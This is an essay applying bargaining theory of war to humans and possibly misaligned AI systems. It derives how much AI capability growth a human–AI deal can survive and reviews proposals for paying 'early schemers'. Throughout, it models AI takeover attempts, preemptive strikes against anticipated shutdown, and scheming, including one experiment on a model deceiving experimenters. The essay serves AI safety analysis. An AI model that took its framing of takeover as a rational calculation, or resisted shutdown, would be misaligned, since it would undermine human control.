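# Pacing AI capability growth so that bargains between humans and AI systems hold

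## Why a change in power can break a bargain between humans and AI systems

Political scientists who use bargaining theory to study war treat a conflict as a failed negotiation. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would nearly always have left both better off, and these researchers try to explain why the two sides sometimes fail to reach one. One explanation is that the balance of power is changing. A side that expects to be much stronger later cannot bind itself to the terms it accepts today. Its opponent can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

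In recent years, a few philosophers and AI safety researchers have applied this reasoning to humans and advanced AI systems. The AI systems are usually the rising party, whose relative power is growing, and humans are the declining party. One remedy is pacing, which means deliberately limiting the size or frequency of gains in AI capability or deployment so that each side keeps a reason to honour its agreements.

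### Why a deal is nearly always available

The standard account comes from *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). For example, two people can split $100 if they agree on the shares. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. To make this general, Fearon has to assume that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; that neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and that the parties can divide the disputed thing finely enough or make up the difference with side payments.

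Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses a version that is easier to calculate with. The rising party's power, p, is the probability that it would win an open conflict. A conflict would destroy a fraction d of the total value at stake, whoever wins. If the total is 1, conflict is worth p(1 − d) to the rising party and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the declining party. These amounts add up to 1 − d, while a peaceful deal divides the full 1, so peace leaves the parties d more to share.

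If an AI side has a 0.05 chance of prevailing in a conflict that would destroy 0.2 of everything at stake, conflict is worth 0.04 to the AI side and 0.76 to humans. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.) Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI side more than 0.04 and less than 0.24 to fighting, and this interval is the bargaining range. As the AI side's chance of prevailing rises, the range moves up, but its width stays equal to the share that conflict would destroy. So a powerful AI side does not by itself make peace impossible, but humans have to give up a larger share to keep it.

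### Why the stronger side's promise is worth little

If there is always a range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict, something must stop them from settling on one. Fearon finds two main obstacles. The first is that each side may hide what it knows about its own strength or resolve, because bluffing can win better terms. The second is a commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side hides anything. Both sides prefer a deal, but one cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has changed.

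Fearon's example is Europe before 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what Russia would do with it in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack while it was still weak. But everyone could see that once Russia was stronger, it would pursue a more aggressive policy, which Austria would have had to accept. In this account, the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, alongside other causes.

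A preventive conflict is one that the declining party starts in order to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position. The alternative is a self-enforcing bargain, which each side prefers to keep at every stage without an outside enforcer. Two periods are enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a value of 1 is at stake this year and again next year, and each side discounts next year's value by a factor δ = 0.96. A conflict this year settles both years, and the winner takes the 80% of the value that survives. If humans have a 0.95 chance of winning, their expected value from fighting now is 0.95 × 0.8 × 1.96, or about 1.49.

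If the AI side's power jumped from 0.05 to 0.7 by next year, conflict would then be worth 0.56 to it. It would accept nothing less, so humans could keep at most 0.44. Even if the AI side took nothing this year, waiting would bring humans only 1 + 0.96 × 0.44, or about 1.42, which is less than they would get by fighting at once.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI side took a tenth each year. Humans would get about 1.76 and the AI side about 0.20, compared with the 0.08 that the AI side could expect from a conflict now. But next year the AI side could get 0.56 by fighting and only 0.1 from the deal, so it would have an incentive to break the deal whatever it had promised this year.

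If p rises only to 0.2, a self-enforcing bargain is possible. Suppose the AI side gets 0.1 this year and 0.2 next year. Humans receive about 1.67 in total, more than the 1.49 they would get from fighting. Next year, the AI side's 0.2 is more than the 0.16 it could win by conflict, and the humans' 0.8 is more than their 0.64. A fixed share of 0.2 in both years would also work. A fixed share is enough as long as today's bargaining range overlaps with next year's, which in this example holds until p passes 0.3. Beyond that, any lasting deal has to let the AI side's share grow.

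Much also depends on which side gets the gains from avoiding conflict. The figures so far are based on the AI side asking only for what it would get from conflict. Fearon's model is harsher because the rising side demands the most the other side will accept.

| AI side's power next year | Humans' best total from waiting, if the AI side asks only for its conflict value | Humans' best total from waiting, if the AI side takes everything peace saves | Humans' total from fighting now |
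|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.49 |

Peace fails once next year's power passes about 0.61 under the lenient assumption, or about 0.36 under the harsh one. Both thresholds are too high for real use because the example covers only two years. When one good year has to make up for many worse ones, a smaller jump in power is enough to break the bargain. Powell's general condition accounts for this.

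### What humans and AI systems could bargain over

States mostly fight over territory, but a developer and an AI system would bargain over less familiar things. The fullest proposal for such a bargain is *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A schemer is an AI system that hides goals its developers did not intend and works against the developers when it expects to get away with it. An early schemer has little prospect of getting its way by force. Stastny and his colleagues put the line at roughly a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

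Developers would offer a misaligned AI system a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent its interests. In return, the system would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report the security holes it knows of, and not try to take over the laboratory. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people have the stability and tools to judge whether the system kept its side of the bargain. Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), also considers cheaper goods, such as computing time to use freely or a promise not to run copies of the system on certain inputs. A developer could also preserve the system's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that someone can compensate it later.

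In a conflict, humans would shut the AI systems down or retrain them until the unwanted goals are gone. The AI systems would try to seize control, perhaps of the developer's own computers first. Conflict need not resemble a war. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses "disagreement" to mean whatever follows when the parties stop cooperating. Mohseni also argues that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. For humans facing a very capable AI side, that can be less than they had before AI existed, so a bargain can hold and still be bad for them.

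The share of resources humans must offer in a deal rises with the AI side's chance of winning, and faster than the simple model suggests. Finnveden imagines offering AI systems half of all future resources. If humans followed through only half the time, and the systems discounted the offer by half again because they were unsure of what they were told, it would be worth about an eighth of the total to them. Finnveden estimates that this would be enough to dissuade a unified AI side from a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, but is hesitant about offering that much. The calculation assumes that the systems share one set of goals and value each extra unit of resources equally. Systems that disagree among themselves, or that want only modest things, could be dissuaded with far less.

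Fast growth can also prevent any deal from being made. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a developer whose controls work so well that it doesn't need a deal, until a single jump in capability produces a system that no credible offer could satisfy, not even $100 billion. The period in which a deal is useful and the developer can still make an offer the system would accept might be very short, and slower growth would lengthen it.

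Pacing alone, however, would not make human promises credible, and Redwood Research regards their credibility as the central bottleneck. An AI system has no legal standing to enforce a contract, and its developer controls most of what it can learn about whether an offer is real.

### Whether there is anyone to bargain with

All of this assumes that the AI system has reasonably steady aims, and it is doubtful that current systems do. The same model may act as if it had different goals under different prompts. The Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the related question of whether a deal with one chat instance would bind any of the others.

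Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AI systems need only act as though they can make deals. They need not have inner experience. The *Taxonomy* is more precise and counts a system as eligible if it behaves better when humans make an offer and is sensitive to whether they follow through. Honey will draw ants to a spot, but ants fail the second condition because they will not refuse more honey later, even if someone took the first lot away. Mohseni's model likewise treats a party's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does.

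Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI developer Anthropic tested whether Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving experimenters if it could object openly to tasks. Some versions of the offer added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to bring its objection directly to Fish. This is a little evidence that having an outlet for objections influences the model, but much weaker evidence that payment does.

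The strength of Pan's reply depends on what humans want from the AI system. One instance in one conversation can be enough to provide evidence of misalignment. But a promise not to seize control has to hold across nearly all instances, in high-stakes settings, for a long time, so the *Taxonomy* places less value on such promises. The bargain in the two-year example depends on such a promise. The example also treats "the AI side" as one party across generations, although Redwood Research thinks two misaligned generations are unlikely to share goals. If they don't, today's system is itself about to lose power to its successor. The model of a single rising party fits best if later systems inherit the aims of earlier ones, or at least if the systems act together against humans.

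### Goldstein's argument for a cap on growth

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's account to conflict between humans and AI systems. Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. A bargaining model is of little use for vastly stronger systems, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

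Within that middle range, Goldstein expects power shifts to make bargains fragile. More data and computing power predictably produce more capable models. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems that improve AI systems could make capabilities grow faster. Sudden gains worry Goldstein most, because a rapid shift leaves the declining side little time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an agreement. When power shifts gradually, rational parties may be able to adjust their terms as they go.

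The argument is persuasive about the direction of the change but gives little indication of its size. Goldstein concedes that there is no obvious way to convert a score on a capability test into p, the chance of victory. A large improvement on tests might therefore change p a great deal or hardly at all.

Goldstein devotes only a few lines of the paper to the remedy. In the introduction, Goldstein writes that humanity should "cap increases in AI capabilities". The later section on interventions is more tentative, suggesting that lowering the chance of war "might involve limiting AI capability growth rates" and restricting how far AI systems can enhance one another, to keep growth from compounding. Both versions limit growth, so systems could still become more capable. Goldstein doesn't specify what the limit should be or how to determine it.

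Such a cap would be hard even to imagine between rival states. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to limit its own strength, because doing so might avoid an attack. But the rising state still makes that decision itself, and Germany in 1914, for example, had no say in how fast Russia modernised its railways.

With AI, humans partly control how much power the other side gains. Developers choose when to train the next model, how much computing power to spend on it, how many copies to run, and what those copies may access. In the two-year example, this means humans can influence next year's p instead of having to accept it or fight over it. If developers can hold p at 0.3, waiting is better for humans than fighting, even if the AI side gets everything that peace saves. Developers would also have reason to allow some growth, because more capable systems do more valuable work.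 The example leaves out this benefit by fixing the total at 1.

Humans only partly control the rate of AI capability growth. A developer that holds back may have competitors that do not, and AI systems that help build their successors may come to influence the rate. Humans are also not a single party, since the company that profits from a larger jump in capability bears only part of the resulting risk.

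## Calculating how much power one AI generation may gain

Developers who can influence how strong the next generation of AI systems will be need to know how large an increase a bargain can survive. Powell's single-step condition gives an upper limit. No peaceful bargain will hold if the declining party can secure more by fighting today than the most the rising party can credibly offer it to wait. A step is one period, the time between one opportunity to fight or renegotiate and the next, which for AI systems could be the time between two model generations.

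### Deriving the limit

In the two-year example, the loss of power affects only one year. In Powell's model, the parties divide a value of 1 every year, without end. Each year counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is the discount factor, so the total value is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.96, the total is 25.

As before, a conflict settles all the years at once, and the winner takes the fraction 1 − d that survives. By fighting this year, humans can secure

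(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

and the AI side can secure

p(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.2, as before, humans can secure 19 and the AI side 1. The two sides would save the remaining 5 by avoiding conflict.

To persuade humans to wait, the AI side must offer them at least 19. It can give up all of this year's value, which is 1. It can also promise them a share of later years, but by then its chance of prevailing will have risen by Δ. From next year on, it could secure (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting, and humans have no reason to believe a promise that would leave it with less. At most, they can count on the rest. Adding that remainder, discounted by one year, to this year's 1 gives the best credible offer:

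1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Every bargain fails if humans can secure more than this by fighting:

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ simplifies this to

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(p + Δ)(1 − d).

Moving the term with Δ to the left and everything else to the right gives

δΔ(1 − d) > d + p(1 − δ)(1 − d),

and dividing by δ(1 − d) gives the limit:

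Δ > p(1 − δ)/δ + d/(δ(1 − d)).

In the running example, the first term on the right is about 0.002 and the second is about 0.260. The AI side's chance of prevailing can therefore rise by about 0.26, from 0.05 to 0.31, before peace becomes impossible. If it rises only to 0.2, the AI side can credibly offer humans up to 21.2, more than the 19 they could get by fighting. If it rises to 0.5, the best credible offer is 15.4, so humans do better by fighting. In the two-year example, the threshold was 0.61 under the same lenient assumption about what the AI side demands. It is lower here because 24 of the 25 units of value come after the change in power.

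As δ approaches 1, the limit tends to d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in the example. This version is easier to interpret. If humans wait, they lose Δ(1 − d) of each later year's value, because they would then fight or bargain from a weaker position. The loss from fighting is d of each year's value. Patient humans will fight when the loss from waiting is larger.

The AI side's starting position makes little difference. If it began with an even chance of winning, the limit would be 0.28 instead of 0.26. The length of a period also matters little, since the limit for a three-month generation is 0.25 at the same yearly discount rate. Impatience matters more. Humans who valued next year at only 0.8 of this year would tolerate a gain of about 0.33, because they would care less about their weaker future position. The value of d has by far the largest effect on the limit.

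### Why a smaller gain can still lead to conflict

Above the limit, no change in the bargaining procedure can make peace possible. The derivation uses only the total available and what each side can guarantee itself, so the result doesn't depend on who makes the offers or how many rounds of talks there are. Powell (2004) proved a general version of this result in *The Inefficient Use of Power* and showed that it is a problem of competing claims. Suppose the AI side's chance of prevailing jumps to 0.5. Humans can claim 19 by fighting today, and what the AI side can claim from next year on is worth 9.6 today. Together the claims come to 28.6, which is more than the 25 available to share.

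The two sides might be able to change some of the proof's assumptions. One is that the AI side can transfer no more than a year's value in any one year. If it could transfer value in advance, an initial transfer worth 4.6 years would be enough to keep the peace even with a jump to 0.5. Another is that every path that avoids conflict will include too large a shift, but developers may have a slower path available.

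Below the limit, peace is possible but not guaranteed. The limit is 0.26 if next year humans will keep everything that avoiding conflict saves and the AI side will accept the bare minimum. If the AI side could demand all of the savings, humans would rather fight than allow a gain of just 0.0125, which would raise the AI side's chance of prevailing from 0.05 to 0.0625. If the two sides split the savings equally, the limit would be about 0.14.

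Powell finds a similar pattern in a model where states bargain over territory that itself gives military power. If the side growing stronger makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, a sudden jump of any size can lead to war, as long as both sides are patient enough. If the weakening side makes the offers, the jump can lead to war only if it exceeds d/(1 − d). A side that keeps more of the savings from avoiding war can lose more power before it prefers to fight.

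This is a serious problem for using 0.26 as a cap. Developers largely set the terms today, because they decide what to offer an AI system and can withdraw the offer, but the calculation depends on who will set the terms after the jump. A developer that allows a gain of 0.25 is assuming that a much stronger AI side will still settle for the least it could expect from a conflict. That assumption is hard to justify for a system whose goals are unknown, so a cautious cap should be much closer to 0.0125 than to 0.26.

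A first-strike advantage lowers the limit further. When humans decide to negotiate, they give the AI side an opportunity to attack first, which reduces the humans' power somewhat even if no one's capabilities change. If striking first adds 0.03 to the attacker's chance of winning, the limit falls from 0.26 to about 0.20. Powell shows that when the parties are very patient, a first-strike advantage can prevent peace even without capability growth if twice the advantage exceeds d/(1 − d).

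Conflict can also become attractive when power isn't shifting. States must keep paying for forces to deter attack, and if these cost more than a war would destroy, at least one side will prefer to fight. Powell cites President Eisenhower's worry in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or dictatorship. Developers likewise have to keep paying for security and monitoring if they don't trust their AI systems. In the running example, both sides' protective spending would have to exceed a fifth of everything at stake, which seems unlikely. If d were much smaller, this would be a more realistic concern.

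### Who would pay for a conflict

The table gives the largest gain compatible with peace for different values of d. It assumes that the AI side starts with a 0.05 chance of prevailing and that the discount factor is 0.96. The last column is Powell's limit, and the other two show how much lower the limit is when humans keep less of what peace saves.

| Share of value that conflict destroys (d) | AI side takes all the savings | Both sides share the savings equally | Humans keep all the savings (Powell's limit) |
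|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.0043 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.062 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.54 | No limit |

If conflict would destroy more than about 48% of the value, the single-step condition never applies, because even an AI side about to become certain of victory could offer humans enough to make waiting worthwhile. But if conflict would destroy only 1% of the value, a gain of just over one percentage point is enough to rule out peace.

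It is difficult to say which row fits a conflict between humans and AI systems. For one thing, d is a share of what the parties value, and they may value very different things. In a version of the model in Powell's 2004 article, each side bears its own cost, and for patient parties only the sum of the two costs matters. If the costs total 0.2, the limit is about 0.21 when humans bear all of them and about 0.20 when the AI side does. (Both are below 0.26 because the winner here receives an undamaged prize and pays for the conflict separately.)

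Humans would probably suffer most of the harm from a conflict. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or cities to lose and that biological weapons may not affect them. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, so attacking them could kill many people. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) make the related point that a conflict that is damaging for humans might not be damaging by the standards of the AI systems involved.

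An AI side with very large ambitions might hardly care about damage to the Earth. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources available to such an AI. This estimate is about sparing the planet after a takeover, but if the Earth is such a small part of what the AI side hopes to gain, the AI side would also lose very little by ruining it in a conflict.

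The limit depends on the sum of what each side would lose by fighting, so it can stay above zero even if the AI side has nothing to lose. Humans' own losses would make them reluctant to fight. The bargain would then survive, but on poor terms for humans, who would accept a larger loss of power because resisting would hurt them too much.

Not every human loss has this effect. In Powell's model, the losing side gets nothing, so destruction that follows an AI victory doesn't make fighting less attractive to humans unless they consider it worse than losing everything at stake. Their decision depends mainly on the damage they would suffer in a conflict they win. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that humans would fight back against a takeover, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If extinction would come mainly with an AI victory, and few deaths with a human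 one, the relevant d could be small even though the overall danger is enormous.

A conflict this year may also destroy much less value than one next year. Powell uses a single d for both, but the two are easy to separate. Shutting down a fairly weak AI side now might lose little more than the work it would have done. If conflict would destroy 0.05 of the value now and 0.2 next year, the limit falls from 0.26 to about 0.08. If it would destroy 0.2 now and 0.05 next year, the limit is about 0.21. So a shutdown that destroys little today reduces the permissible gain much more than a takeover that destroys little later.

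When bargaining fails for this reason, developers shut the systems down while they still can. Many people would be satisfied with that, although a lasting deal could have been better for both sides. The greater danger is that the AI systems anticipate the shutdown and strike first. Goldstein notes that a rising party may do this when it expects a preventive attack.

### Whether better AI would make a takeover cheaper

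The calculation so far assumes that d stays the same as the AI side's power grows, but the same improvements in AI could change both. If a takeover would involve smaller losses as AI systems improve, the limit gets tighter with each generation, and a gain that was safe for one generation may not be safe for the next.

One good reason to expect this is Goldstein's point that vastly stronger systems would lose almost nothing by fighting. The post *AGI and war* gives an economic reason. Human labour currently accounts for most of the value of production, so an attacker who killed the population would destroy most of what they hoped to gain. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this protection, because they could take over factories and power stations without needing the people who run them.

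The main reason to expect the opposite is that a conflict between humans and AI systems could be hard to contain. Human wars often stop short of total destruction because both sides recognise boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein argues that many of these boundaries would be missing in a conflict with AI systems. For example, humans could not offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of their own if there were no AI civilians. Without such boundaries, even a small conflict might escalate and become very destructive.

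Both arguments could be right at different times. Two sides of similar strength, with no shared limits on how they fight, could do enormous damage, so d might be high in the middle of the range. Once the AI side was strong enough to win quickly and no longer needed human workers, d would fall. This would be a problem for a developer that had set its cap while d was high, because it would be allowing its largest gains just as the limit was about to shrink.

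No one has measured d for this kind of conflict, and the arguments about it are speculative. For keeping a bargain, assuming too high a value is worse than assuming too low a value, because it may permit a jump that would break any agreement, whereas the opposite mistake gives up some capability that the developer could have had safely. This is a reason to start from the upper rows of the table, where even Powell's limit allows a gain of no more than about 0.06.

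### How quickly states gain power

Economic growth probably changes the balance of power between states too slowly to break a bargain in a single step. Powell suggests this in the 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, but adds that plausible values for the parameters of such a simple model are extremely hard to find. The answer again depends on d. Suppose that a state's chance of victory rose by 0.07 in one year. With the other numbers from the running example, this shift would rule out peace only if a war destroyed less than about 6 percent of the value at stake.

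The best direct evidence Powell cites for the mechanism comes from elections, which can transfer power overnight. Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets an executive strike out individual spending items, when they expected to lose control of a state legislature. They were locking in their policies while they could. This supports the idea that people act early when they expect to lose power, but it falls far short of showing that they would start a war.

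States can also gain power quickly by building weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. A new AI model resembles military investment more than economic growth, because a developer spends months training it and can then put it to work all at once. The comparison doesn't settle whether a model's release would change p by 0.01 or 0.3, because equal gains in capability can have very unequal effects on the chance of victory.

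A developer could also satisfy the single-step condition without slowing down. Twelve monthly gains of 0.05 are each far below 0.26, yet together they would raise the AI side's chance of prevailing from 0.05 to 0.65 within a year. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, so a cap on each step is not enough.

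## Checking whether many small gains add up to a broken bargain

Once the twelve monthly gains have raised the AI side's chance of prevailing to 0.65, it would accept no less than 0.52 of each year's value (0.65 × 0.8), so humans could keep at most 0.48. At the start of the year, when the AI side's chance is still 0.05, humans can secure 0.76 of every year's value by fighting. Even receiving everything for one year wouldn't make up for the loss in all the later years. Humans who foresee the whole series would therefore rather fight at the start, even though they would accept any one of the twelve gains on its own.

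Powell's condition for war covers only shifts in power from one period to the next. Krainin lets power shift over any number of periods and finds that war becomes unavoidable in more cases. Economic growth that is too slow to break a bargain in any one year, for example, may still break it over decades. The result connects bargaining theory to the older Power Transition Theory, which traces major wars to long-term changes in the relative strength of great powers.

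### The cumulative condition

The derivation extends the one for a single step. Let p be the AI side's power today and q its power after T years. As before, humans can secure (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting today.

If they wait, the most they can receive in the first T years is everything, which is worth

1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ).

After that, the AI side can secure q(1 − d) of each year's value by fighting, so humans can count on no more than the rest. Discounted to today, the rest is worth

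δᵀ[1 − q(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

The two amounts add up to [1 − δᵀq(1 − d)]/(1 − δ). Every bargain fails if humans can secure more than this by fighting today:

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δᵀq(1 − d).

Dividing by 1 − d and rearranging gives the cumulative condition:

δᵀq > p + d/(1 − d).

With T = 1, this is Powell's condition. In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so conflict is unavoidable if the AI side's future power, discounted to today, ever exceeds 0.30.

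An assessor has to check that the planned series passes in every year, and it does if it passes in the year when δᵀq peaks, which is the hardest test. As time passes, q grows and δᵀ shrinks. While the AI side's power grows by more than about 4 percent a year, the value of its future ability to fight, as seen from today, rises. Once growth drops below that rate, discounting outweighs growth and the value falls.

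Suppose the AI side gains 0.05 a year, less than a fifth of Powell's limit of 0.26. After six years its power is 0.35, which is worth 0.27 today. After seven years its power is 0.40, which is worth just over 0.30 today, and no bargain can hold.

Small yearly gains can also break a bargain between more evenly matched sides. Suppose a rising state has a one-in-three chance of winning, war destroys a fifth of the value and the discount factor is 0.96. Under the formula, war becomes unavoidable if the state's power grows by at least 82 percent in one year, 38 percent a year for two years, 17 percent a year for five years or 9 percent a year for twelve years.

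As the growth is spread over more years, the yearly rate needed to cause war falls steeply, but the total gain needed rises. The single jump of 82 percent brings the rising state's chance of winning to 0.61, while twelve years at 9 percent brings it to about 0.95. If the growth took fourteen years or more, war would be avoidable even if the rising state were certain to win at the end, because the declining state would have had so many good years first.

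So spreading out a gain can help. If the same rising state's chance of winning increases by 85 percent in one step, from 0.33 to 0.62, war follows, but if the increase takes ten years, the sides can avoid war. War follows when the final power, discounted to today, is worth more than 0.58. It is worth 0.59 in the fast case and 0.41 in the slow one. This result depends on the discount factor of 0.96. At 0.995, the final power would still be worth almost 0.59 after ten years, and the slow version would also end in war.

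### When a speed limit becomes a ceiling

A developer can apply the same formula to a plan that raises the AI side's power from 0.05 in ten equal yearly steps. Ten years of discounting at 0.96 multiplies a future value by 0.665, so the AI side's final power can be at most 0.30/0.665, or about 0.45. That allows a total gain of 0.40, or about 0.040 a year, which is less than a sixth of the single-step limit.

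If each of the ten steps takes two years, the limit per step rises to about 0.063 and the final power to 0.68. The developer can make larger jumps, but power grows by only 0.031 a year. At about that pace, the AI side could keep gaining power until it was certain to win, after just over thirty years, without ever meeting the condition.

All of this extra room comes from discounting. As δ approaches 1, the limit on each of ten steps falls to 0.025, whether a step takes a month or a decade. With a hundred steps, each could be at most 0.0025. The AI side's power can't exceed 0.30 in any of these cases.

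This ceiling exists because people who care equally about all future years care only about where the process ends. By fighting today, humans can secure 0.76 of each year's value. If the AI side's power settles at 0.30, the most humans can keep afterwards is also 0.76 (1 − 0.30 × 0.8). If it settles any higher, they would have done better to fight, no matter how many years the rise took.

For patient parties, a limit on speed protects the bargain only if growth eventually stops. The ceiling on the AI side's power is its starting power plus d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that conflict would destroy. A smaller d lowers the ceiling, from about 0.10 when d is 5 percent to about 0.06 when d is 1 percent. If conflict would destroy about half the value, there is no ceiling.

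Slower growth might still help in a way that the formula leaves out. Humans could use the extra time to improve their defences, and because power is relative, this would change the series of gains. A developer can't count on this without a reason to think that defences will catch up. If they won't, a year's delay only postpones the same endpoint by a year.

These limits assume that humans keep the savings from avoiding conflict. If the two sides split the savings equally, the ceiling for patient parties is about 0.18. If the AI side takes all the savings, patient humans would not accept any growth. Humans with a discount factor of 0.96 would then accept a constant gain of at most 0.0125 a year, however long the series lasts, which is the same as their single-step limit. The cumulative check therefore matters most to developers who assume that humans keep the savings. Over a ten-year series,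 it cuts their cap from 0.26 to 0.040, while the cap for developers who assume the AI side takes all the savings does not change.

Developers also have to keep measuring the ceiling from the original starting point. Suppose they let the AI side reach 0.30 and then repeat the calculation as if 0.30 were the start. The new ceiling would be 0.55, the next would be 0.80, and after that there would be no ceiling. Each plan would pass the check on its own. But humans who expected the developers to keep recalculating would have fought at 0.05, because they would not have expected growth to stop at 0.30.

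### How much to discount when survival is at stake

The discount factor determines whether pacing allows decades of growth or almost none. The table shows the most power the AI side can have after 10, 20 and 30 years without breaking the bargain. It uses the running example and assumes that humans keep all the savings.

| Yearly discount factor | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
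|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.68 | No limit |
| 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.995 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Economists have argued about the right rate for decades, mainly because of climate change. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed experts on the social discount rate, which governments use to compare future costs and benefits with present ones. More than three-quarters found 2 percent a year acceptable, which corresponds roughly to the second row.

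However, that rate is based partly on the expectation that people will be richer. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so it is reasonable to discount future dollars. It is much harder to argue that staying alive, or keeping control of one's society, matters less to richer people. For these stakes, a better guide is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts future wellbeing only because it comes later. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes a survey that found much disagreement about this rate. The median answer was 0.5 percent, the mean 1.1 percent, and the most common zero. The median corresponds to the third row and zero to the fixed ceiling of 0.30.

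One widely accepted reason to discount survival itself is that something unrelated to the bargain, such as an asteroid, might end human life before the later years arrive. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, allowed 0.1 percent a year for this, which gives the bottom row. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. The essay adds that only true extinction justifies this kind of discounting, and that even a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive. The bargaining model already includes the danger from AI in p. An assessor who also reduced δ to allow for that danger would count it twice, and would permit faster growth because AI was dangerous.

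The total at stake may also grow. Economic growth of about 4 percent a year would cancel out a discount factor of 0.96, because there would be more to win or lose each year. Faster growth from AI systems would push the calculation towards the fixed ceiling.

But the people who decide whether to fight may be less patient than an economist advising them. A politician may care mostly about the next election, and a company about next year's revenue. They would tolerate a larger shift in power because the harm would fall on their successors. Their impatience would make conflict less likely, but it would leave people who have no say in the decision worse off.

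Political scientists usually use a constant discount factor because it is convenient. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, point out that their field has paid little attention to how people trade the present against the future, and describe several ways real choices depart from the standard model. In one well-known pattern, hyperbolic discounting, people discount the near future steeply but distinguish little between one distant year and the next. A government that discounted like this might agree that it should act before the AI side became too strong, yet keep preferring one more year of peace.

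Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* argues that patience helps to enforce a deal, because patient parties have more future cooperation to lose, but also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer. A shift in power adds another problem, because patient humans give full weight to the bad years at the end.

### How patient the AI side might be

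The cumulative condition compares two streams of value that humans would receive, so human patience matters most. The AI side's patience affects whether it will wait for its power to grow. A rising party normally has good reason to wait, but a system that expects developers to shut it down or replace it may not.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this choice. An AI system earns the same reward in each period until humans shut it down, or it can take a one-time penalty to seize control, after which no one can shut it down. A cooperative system discounts each future period twice, once for the delay and once for the chance that it will no longer be running. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, it values the future as if its discount factor were about 0.98.

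Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and a takeover is worth 99 minus whatever the system loses by fighting. The system does better by taking over unless it would lose more than about 49 periods of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth slightly more than a takeover with no losses. So a far-sighted system has more reason to fight, even when the risk of shutdown is small.

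In Saklakov's model, a takeover always succeeds, so the model describes an early system poorly. If failure left the system with nothing, a takeover in the 0.99 case would need a better than even chance of success to be worth attempting, even if the attempt had no other downside. At a 0.05 chance, it would be worth about 5 periods of reward, compared with 50 for cooperating. The threat of shutdown therefore does little harm while the AI side is weak, but it gives a patient AI side more reason to attack as its chances improve.

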